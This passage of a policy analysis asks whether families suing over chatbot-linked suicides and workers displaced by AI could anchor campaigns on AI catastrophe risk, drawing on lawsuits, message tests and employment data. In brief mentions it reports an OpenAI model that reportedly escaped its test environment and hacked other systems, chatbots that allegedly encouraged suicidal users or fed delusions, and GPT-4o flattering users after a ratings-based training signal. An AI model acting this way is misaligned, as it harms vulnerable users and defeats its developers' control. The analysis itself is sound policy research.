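We could conclude little from a small effect in that comparison, because the headlines were about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. A campaigner would expect a story about a particular person to have a larger effect.

### What a named victim adds

That expectation has a long history in psychology. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars and invited them to give some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans, a pattern psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. When the researchers put the statistics next to Rokia's story, donations fell towards the lower level. The second result is worrying for a campaign on catastrophe, which would start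 with one child and move on to millions of people.

Neither result looks secure now. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated two of the experiments online with about 1,000 people, and reported in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024) that naming a victim made no difference to giving. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's responses, which accounts for roughly a quarter of one percent of the variation in those responses. A name and a photograph alone may do little for a campaign.

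Research on climate change offers a little more hope, because it measures political action instead of charity. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes an experiment in which some people watched an abstract video about climate change and others watched a video about villages that climate change could destroy. The second group was angrier and more willing to act. The villages were still standing, so people who face a disaster may be able to take the place of people who have suffered one. Overall, though, attempts to make climate change feel less distant have had inconsistent results.

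A story may also work for reasons that have nothing to do with victims. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, told roughly 6,000 people about a large American climate law. The information alone did not lead them to do more for the climate. A short fictional film about campaigners whose work led up to such a law raised the number who looked for information about climate marches by 54 percent, and donations to lobbying groups by 19 percent. The film also did far more than the information alone to convince people that the government responds to citizens, a belief Gamson would have called agency. These results suggest that a campaign should show how a family fought back and what changed, as well as what the family lost.

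Trippenbach's team has another explanation for the force of the suicide stories, the "self-reference effect", people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to themselves. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits them with a different idea, that an extinction story fails because it has no victim to rescue. A data labeler in Kenya could move an American audience if victims matter most, but probably won't if self-reference does. In that case, a laid-off programmer will mostly move other programmers. The message test doesn't clearly support either idea. People without children ranked the messages about children second, which self-reference alone doesn't explain. But a line in the voice of a victim, someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

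### What made catastrophe plausible

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested the sequence that many advocates recommend, from present harms to catastrophe. It ran two rounds of dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the plan was to start with concerns people already had, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks.

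In the July round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The appeal to present harms therefore did not make catastrophe believable to conservatives, even with famous people behind the warning.

Before the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real.

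This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and mentions no control group. It also changed the script in other ways between rounds. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the better-received argument that it is dehumanising. The scripts also covered present harms, so nobody can tell whether the incident would have worked as well without them.

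Perhaps more importantly, participants in the July round backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own AI safety laws, and more local say over data centres. Most of them could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

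If the same is true of the wider public, a campaign only has to attach popular policies to a cause people care about, without making anyone believe that AI could cause extinction. But people will agree in a focus group to policies they would never write to a legislator about. Conservatives also liked specific measures much better than "more regulation", so a survey that asks about regulation in general could miss support for specific measures.

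### The missing experiment

A campaign could measure carry-over on its own mailing list, but the Engagious results are a reason to test a real incident in the same experiment as a victim's story. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

| | No incident | Incident described |
|---|---|---|
| **No victim** | An ordinary article about AI | The incident alone |
| **Victim's story** | The story alone | The story, then the incident |

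The story should come from a real claimant who has agreed to its use, and it should include the company's best reply, since a campaign's audience will hear that reply too. The ordinary article should be about the same length and involve no harm. If the story alone produces more support for measures against catastrophe than the ordinary article does, that is carry-over, and if it produces less, that is diversion. Comparing the incident alone with the ordinary article would show whether a campaign can raise support without a victim. Comparing the incident alone with the incident and story together would show whether a victim adds anything.

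For the main outcome, everyone could sign a real petition for one specific measure, such as independent tests of whether new models can help build weapons. They would then choose one of two letters to send to their representative, one asking for those tests and the other for age checks on chatbots. The petition would show whether support for catastrophe measures grows when people don't have to give up anything else, and the choice of letter would show which cause they favor when they can support only one.

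If a quarter of the people who read the ordinary article sign the petition, about the share who signed in the British trial, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 in total, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or possibly 1,600 in each of two countries. At those prices, recruiting 5,000 people would cost about $20,000 to $40,000. Testing whether the incident makes the victim's story itself more effective would take about twice as many people.

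One story would represent only one group of claimants. Readers' responses to a bereaved mother's story reveal little about how they would respond to a novelist suing over training data. Each of the other four groups would need its own story and another 1,250 readers, bringing the total to about 10,000. As in a mailing-list trial, the researchers should also follow up some weeks later with a different petition and no reminder of what people had read.

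If the victim's story alone does no better than the ordinary article and the incident alone does much better, a campaign on catastrophe would do best to publicise incidents rather than build itself around claimants. If the story raises signatures on the petition but most of its readers then choose the letter about age checks, the campaign could still use claimants, but only if their own demands included the catastrophe measure.

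## Families suing over chatbot harm

Families who say a chatbot harmed someone they love can point to a victim and accuse a company, which a campaign on catastrophe cannot do. Their subject is also popular, since messages about children came second in the American message test. One mother filed the first suit in 2024, and by the end of 2026 nine American states had also sued.

### How the cases grew

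Megan Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued in October 2024 after her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented personalities. Her suit named the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, though the ruling applied only to that early stage of the case. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states on undisclosed terms.

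By then the Raines had sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam. In November 2025 the two organisations behind Garcia's suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in these eight cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The plaintiffs in the other three cases survived, and say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or caused a breakdown.

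In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted the seven families' request to coordinate their cases with the Raines' and added four newer ones. A bank filed one of the four for the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself. The son's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss that suit merely because a similar one was under way in California.

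In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had chosen "the AI race over the safety and security of our kids" (Gold, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. But each filed in its own courts, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will now consider many of the same claims.

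Four more private suits were filed on the same day as the states' suits, and Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the total against OpenAI in the dozens. In November a suit alleged that Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

### What the families have to prove

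The families' lawyers treat a chatbot as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. This approach matters because American law shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and the Constitution protects speech. The judge in Garcia's case accepted it for claims about how Character.AI built its app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

In a defective design claim, the plaintiff argues that a product was more dangerous than it should have been. In California, a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design helped cause the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the features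 the families object to: ChatGPT remembers intimate details, imitates empathy, agrees with its users, prompts them to keep talking and is available at any hour. The petition also says that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing.

Failure to warn is a narrower claim that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell its users. Wrongful death lets relatives recover their own losses, but they must first prove some other fault. Four of the eight original cases add negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself. The petition cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting a suicide.

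The companies' best defense is to dispute that their chatbots caused the harm. In its November 2025 reply to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions.

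OpenAI's usage figures also help its defense on causation. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whether or not they had used ChatGPT, so a death that follows long conversations does not show that the conversations caused it. But the same estimate makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen such users. California juries also ask whether a product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and a death can have several. The chat logs will therefore matter more than Adam's medical history alone.

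The states have an easier task because they mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers by calling ChatGPT safe, and a state can usually win on deception without proving that the product killed anybody. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, under a doctrine that lets governments act against harm to a whole community, and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable.

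OpenAI also says it has dealt with much of the problem. According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the incidents Florida cites, in February 2026. The company says it has since added more advanced safety features. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

### How strong an anchor the families make

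The families pass test 1, on identifiable people already harmed, more easily than most claimants could, because the evidence includes a written record of the chatbot's messages. Whether ChatGPT caused the deaths remains an open question.

The families' cases also do well on test 2, which asks whether an AI company's decision is to blame. The strongest evidence is the Raines' allegation that OpenAI could cut off requests for copyrighted text but let conversations about suicide continue. The murder cases are weaker because another person did the killing. Florida's suit relies partly on mass shootings, for which most people will blame the gunman before the chatbot.

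On test 3, the claimants are willing to speak. Garcia, Matthew Raine and the Texas mother identified as Jane Doe all testified before a Senate committee in September 2025. How well they are organised is less clear. When seven families asked the San Francisco court to coordinate the cases, OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The judge put every case on hold until a coordinating judge took over, even the Raines', which had been filed first.

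The lawyers are better organised than the families, since the same two groups appear in many of the cases. A campaign can work with these lawyers, but they owe loyalty to their clients, who decide whether to settle. If OpenAI offers a bereaved couple a large sum and better parental controls, their lawyer can't advise them to refuse for the good of a movement.

The best evidence on test 4, public sympathy, comes from elected officials. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies to stop harming children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have Republican attorneys general, which helps a movement that needs conservatives. But general sympathy has so far brought far fewer states into court against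 OpenAI than against Meta, where 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation.

Sympathy also depends on which family a campaign puts forward. A parent who lost a 16-year-old will move more people than the widow of a 48-year-old man, so campaigners and legislators will tend to talk about children. That makes age limits look like the answer, although three of the five people who died in the original cases were adults. The adults' stories are harder to tell, but they make a better argument for rules that cover the model itself.

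### Whether the deaths share a cause with catastrophe

Someone connecting these cases with catastrophe risk would probably argue that AI companies release systems before they can predict or control how the systems will behave. On this view, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager and an agent that escapes its test environment both result from the same haste.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard test results looked fine, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. Researchers who study loss of control worry about the same kind of failure, in which a developer rewards what it can measure and gets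 behaviour it did not want. The update came two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it can't have contributed to it.

The counter-argument is that chatbots hurt people because companies design them to hold attention. The families' own petition mostly describes such design choices, alleging for example that OpenAI "calibrated" ChatGPT's mannerisms to convey empathy. If that is right, the software did roughly what its makers wanted. Social media companies faced similar accusations over products that nobody expected to escape human control. A company could fix the problem with age checks, shorter conversations and a less ingratiating manner while still training more powerful models.

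The thumbs-up episode fits both accounts, since the signal that misled OpenAI measured how much users liked the answers. But the accounts lead to different predictions. If engagement is the cause, deaths and breakdowns should become rarer as companies redesign their chatbots, even if the models become more capable. If poor control is the cause, new and unexpected kinds of harm should keep appearing after each fix. The retirement of GPT-4o gives researchers a chance to check these predictions, though lawsuits are filed months or years after the events they describe.

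The families' lawyers have a practical reason to prefer the engagement account. To win on failure to warn, they must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger. A campaigner who says that nobody can predict what these systems will do comes awkwardly close to OpenAI's defence that it could not foresee how Adam used ChatGPT. The lawyers and campaigners could agree on a narrower claim, that OpenAI would have found the danger if it had taken enough time to test. The Raines already make this claim, alleging that the company squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week.

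The state suits do more to connect the two problems. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints raise "rogue" agents alongside harm to children, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face hack. Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states also fault OpenAI for not fulfilling a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, presumably the one it made in 2023 to the team Jan Leike co-led. The press has made the link too, as the headline of the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts the agents before the children.

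These complaints connect the deaths to the escaped agent through deception. OpenAI said its products were safe, and the deaths and the escape are both evidence that it had no right to say so. That argument would hold even if the engagement account were correct about every death.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, is the closest example in these cases of concern about present victims carrying over to catastrophe. She joined the 2025 letter about children. A year later she led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face hack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and two months after that she sued over both. Having already accused AI companies of hurting children, she may have been quicker to distrust OpenAI about its agents. But a hack that lasted for days was reason enough to write to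 the company, and she might have done so without the earlier letter. The Engagious focus groups support the second explanation, since the real incident made catastrophe believable to conservatives.

The families therefore partly pass test 5. Like catastrophe campaigners, they complain of rushed testing and false assurances, but it is unsettled whether the deaths and a future loss of control would have the same technical cause.

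### What they ask for and what they have won

Test 6 is whether granting the claimants' demands would reduce catastrophe risk, and most of the families' demands would not. The Raines ask mainly for age checks, parental controls and an end to conversations about suicide methods. Florida wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data about children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

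The eight states suing OpenAI may have asked for much more. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), from China's state news agency, says that some of their demands would limit work on self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. Few people campaigning against extinction risk would ask a court for more. A judge may well refuse these demands, because consumer protection law governs what a company tells and sells to a state's residents, and a model still in development has not been sold to anyone.

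The states could also give up their demand about self-improving models in a settlement. Newsroom America describes their strategy as the one that won $942 million from Meta. If OpenAI offers a similar settlement, with money and better protection for teenagers, the attorneys general will have something to show voters, and the demand would be easy to drop. A campaign that wants to influence these cases should probably concentrate on keeping that demand, since the attorneys general will pursue the rest without help. Another suit, filed in November 2026, seeks to halt AI development.

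Laws have come faster than judgments. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which Garcia had campaigned for. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them the chatbot is artificial, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A New York law that took effect the following month also requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. In Congress, senators from both parties proposed barring minors from AI companions.

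Newsom signed SB 243, California's chatbot law, two weeks after SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, so neither subject kept the other from becoming law that session. But the two laws have little connection. From 2027, chatbot companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services, while developers of the largest models report safety incidents to the emergency services office. A suicide prevention official who reads about a chatbot that keeps defeating its maker's safeguards has no duty to tell the officials who monitor loss of control.

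On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. He thought it might effectively ban children from using the technology. The veto is also a loss for catastrophe campaigners, because the bill would have made companies establish how a system behaves before releasing it to a large group of users. A similar law on weapons or hacking capabilities would give campaigners much of what they want, and legislators who had already voted for the principle might find it easier to extend.

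The families probably pass test 7, since their claim has already outlasted one law. In August 2026, ten months after SB 243, the Raines were still pressing California for chatbot "guardrails", according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. New models and new companies will also bring new plaintiffs, as the Gemini suit did. Industry resistance may prolong the fight, since Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to block a California law on children and social media. But the claim could last for years and still concern only children and chatbots. Legislators already treat child safety as a special case, including many who favour preemption, a federal law or order that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

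### What parents say about extinction

Some bereaved parents have come close to arguing that AI is being released too hastily. In his Senate testimony, Matthew Raine recalled that on the day Adam died, Altman had defended releasing AI systems and learning from feedback while the stakes were relatively low. Altman had said this in a public talk. Raine asked who the stakes were low for. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market.

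Anyone worried about catastrophe could ask Altman the same question. Learning from mistakes after release works only if people survive them, and it becomes harder to defend as the systems become more capable. But Raine was asking for the withdrawal of one product. Neither fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) nor support for a pause in development appears among the demands in his suit or the complaints in the families' petition. This doesn't mean the parents disagree with either. Plaintiffs ask for what a court might grant, and a reporter interviewing a grieving mother about her son is unlikely to ask about self-improving machines.

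Other people have linked harm to children with the dangers of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's announcement on superintelligence, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asking whether AI needs to "groom our kids". He said that this, along with addictive content and advertising, is what the big companies mean by superintelligence. The same announcement quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. People who signed for Gordon-Levitt's reason might be content with chatbots that no longer did what he objected to, but that would not address the risk Russell described.

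In September 2026, CNN reported on parents who fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three who had left her job as a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to start an organisation on AI and jobs. She read insiders' warnings on her phone just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye, and told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". The warnings were probably those that three Anthropic researchers had made earlier that month. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned to say that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

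Kinder's story is encouraging for a campaign on catastrophe, but not for one built around claimants. A warning from people inside the industry frightened her, and being a parent made it personal. CNN did not present her as someone whose child a chatbot had harmed, so perhaps parents can care about extinction without first hearing about a victim. But she knew far more about AI than most parents do, so she is a poor guide to how others would react.

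A column in ParentMap, a magazine for parents, shows on a small scale how easily present harms can divert attention from catastrophe. The writer, a psychologist, admits that the fear of AI escaping human control is terrifying, but sets "doomsday scenarios" aside to discuss what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms. That is sensible advice for a parent with a teenager.

An advocate could start by asking the families, through their lawyers, whether they would support independent tests of new models for dangerous capabilities. Some may say yes, since they already accuse OpenAI of testing too little. If they decline or have no opinion, a campaign about extinction should not use their children's names.

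## Workers displaced by AI

Millions of people could lose their jobs to AI, and messages about jobs ranked first in the American message test. A campaign about displaced workers might therefore reach far more people than one about bereaved families. It would first have to find the workers, and economists disagree about how many there are.

### How many jobs AI has taken

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off staff find work and tracks the job cuts American employers announce. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts, and for 214,218 since 2023, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 20,992 cuts in November, up from 1,265 in October.

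A jump that large suggests the count depends on a few big announcements. The firm's own summary, Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), puts consumer products companies first in November, with 16,807 cuts, and Ohio first among the states, with 15,790. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and gave AI as one of its reasons. This four-year plan therefore probably accounts for much of the November total, and few of the affected workers can have lost their jobs yet.

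Employers also have a motive to blame AI, since investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) note in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts of all kinds in 2026 than in the same months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with mass replacement. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

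In summer 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, while 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Challenger's count. But the estimate rests on about 40 people who said yes, and people who lose a job often can only guess why.

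Most of the harm may have fallen on people who were never hired. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from the payroll company ADP. By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed group and grown by about 10 percent in the comparison group, so roughly half the gap reflects growth in less exposed occupations. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in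 ADP's data than in national surveys.

Studies elsewhere conflict. According to the research review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a Danish study found that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among young workers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that, across 110 economies, job advertisements fell further in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly further for junior posts than for senior ones.

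Fairlie and Wu studied Americans who had just finished college, the group that ought to suffer first. Unemployment among them did not spike in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when the researchers included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. For workers of all ages, Stanford's economic policy institute SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed. The national unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

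Junior hiring can fall while unemployment stays steady, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. They write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", in a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). They add that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

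On the evidence up to late 2026, AI has probably cost some people their jobs and made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but nobody has shown mass displacement. The typical victim may be someone in their early twenties who never got an interview and has no way to find out why.

### Why blame is hard to fix

When a company replaces its customer-service staff with a chatbot, the company decides which workers to lay off. The AI developer sold the company a subscription, and another customer may have bought the same subscription to expand its business.

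Most American employees work "at will", which means that an employer may dismiss them for almost any reason, including that a machine is cheaper. Many workers displaced by AI therefore have no claim against their employer. Most have no claim against the seller of the AI either, because a claim over a defective product usually requires an injury to a person or to property and assumes that the product failed, whereas these workers lost wages because it worked.

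Software makers can be liable when their product evaluates a particular person. In 2024 a federal judge allowed Derek Mobley, a job applicant, to pursue a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him. A claim like his, which alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, wouldn't help a worker whose job had disappeared.

Without lawsuits, campaigners also can't get the internal documents that courts can force companies to hand over. Public statistics won't replace those documents. The unemployment rate and unemployment insurance claims also respond to disasters, downturns and the seasons, so changes in either are difficult to trace to the gradual adoption of AI, as Equitable Growth explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

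AI executives have nevertheless made themselves easier to blame. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," Sam Altman said in 2023, one of several such predictions that Mills Rodrigo (2026) collects in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, reads this as a claim on nearly all such work, although Anthropic wrote of making those workers more productive. Gamson would have preferred a company that predicts a harm and profits from it to a target as vague as "automation". Still, a prediction doesn't show that the company caused any particular dismissal.

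### Why job loss has not divided the parties

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) asked why politicians had made so little use of a fear that many voters share. They ran a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, before most of the evidence on hiring appeared.

Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, except for a control group of 3,304, who read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Participants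 then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

Even in the control group, which was given no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each statement's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

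| Statement | Wants intervention | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The pessimistic statement, the only one that a campaign for workers would use, didn't put people off signing. It persuaded more of them that politicians should act but didn't make more of them willing to act themselves. This fits the earlier focus groups, where people seldom linked fears about jobs to politics. As the paper describes it, the statement also didn't blame any company, so an angrier message might have done better.

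Only about 3 percent of participants followed the link at the end of the survey and signed a petition on Change.org. Of those, 52 percent signed the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

The researchers offer several reasons why the issue has not polarised voters. The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions converged. A populist party gains little from an extreme position when the public is moderate, and no party knows which voters will lose out. The pessimistic statement raised support for redistribution and regulation no more than the optimistic one did, so it gave the left no special advantage. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

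Campaigners should be encouraged that the statements changed what people wanted from government without making them think their own jobs were at greater risk. The researchers infer that people worry about workers in general, which counts against the idea that a laid-off programmer will win sympathy only from other programmers. Since then, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities has risen from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac poll cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*.

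### What unions and politicians want

The mildest demand is for information. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but not to say whether AI was the reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill would give campaigners better evidence but would not itself make any AI system safer.

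Many of the other demands concern money. In a union poll, 78 percent of voters said workers should share in the profits AI creates, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on robots. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Public equity stakes have support within the industry. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies give up shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, to be distributed to every adult.

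Some unions want to limit where employers use AI. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, wants Washington to require a human safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The Hollywood writers' contract already sets rules for studios' use of AI on scripts, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won terms on consent and payment for digital copies of its members, as Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI* describes. These rules apply to employers and don't restrict what AI developers train.

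Construction unions stand to gain from faster AI because their members build data centres. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades are already profiting from the boom. Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026) covers the divide between unions that gain construction work and unions that fear replacement. A halt to training larger models would immediately threaten those construction jobs, and many members may never notice the protection it gave them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that public opposition to data centres puts these unions in a strong position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of profits from AI companies.

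Union support for a pause depends on the kind of pause. In April 2026 several union leaders, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, appeared with Sanders to warn about AI. Futurism's *Injury to One* reports that they renewed his call for a pause until displaced workers have safety nets. Congress could meet that condition by passing generous unemployment benefits, and development could then resume even if the models were no safer.

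Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), has gone much further. In her newsletter *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, on 1 December 2026, she called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until independently verified safeguards exist. She would also prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without people. Campaigners on catastrophe already make these demands, and independent verification would require some form of testing. But she wrote in her own name, and her newsletter does not commit the union's members to her position.

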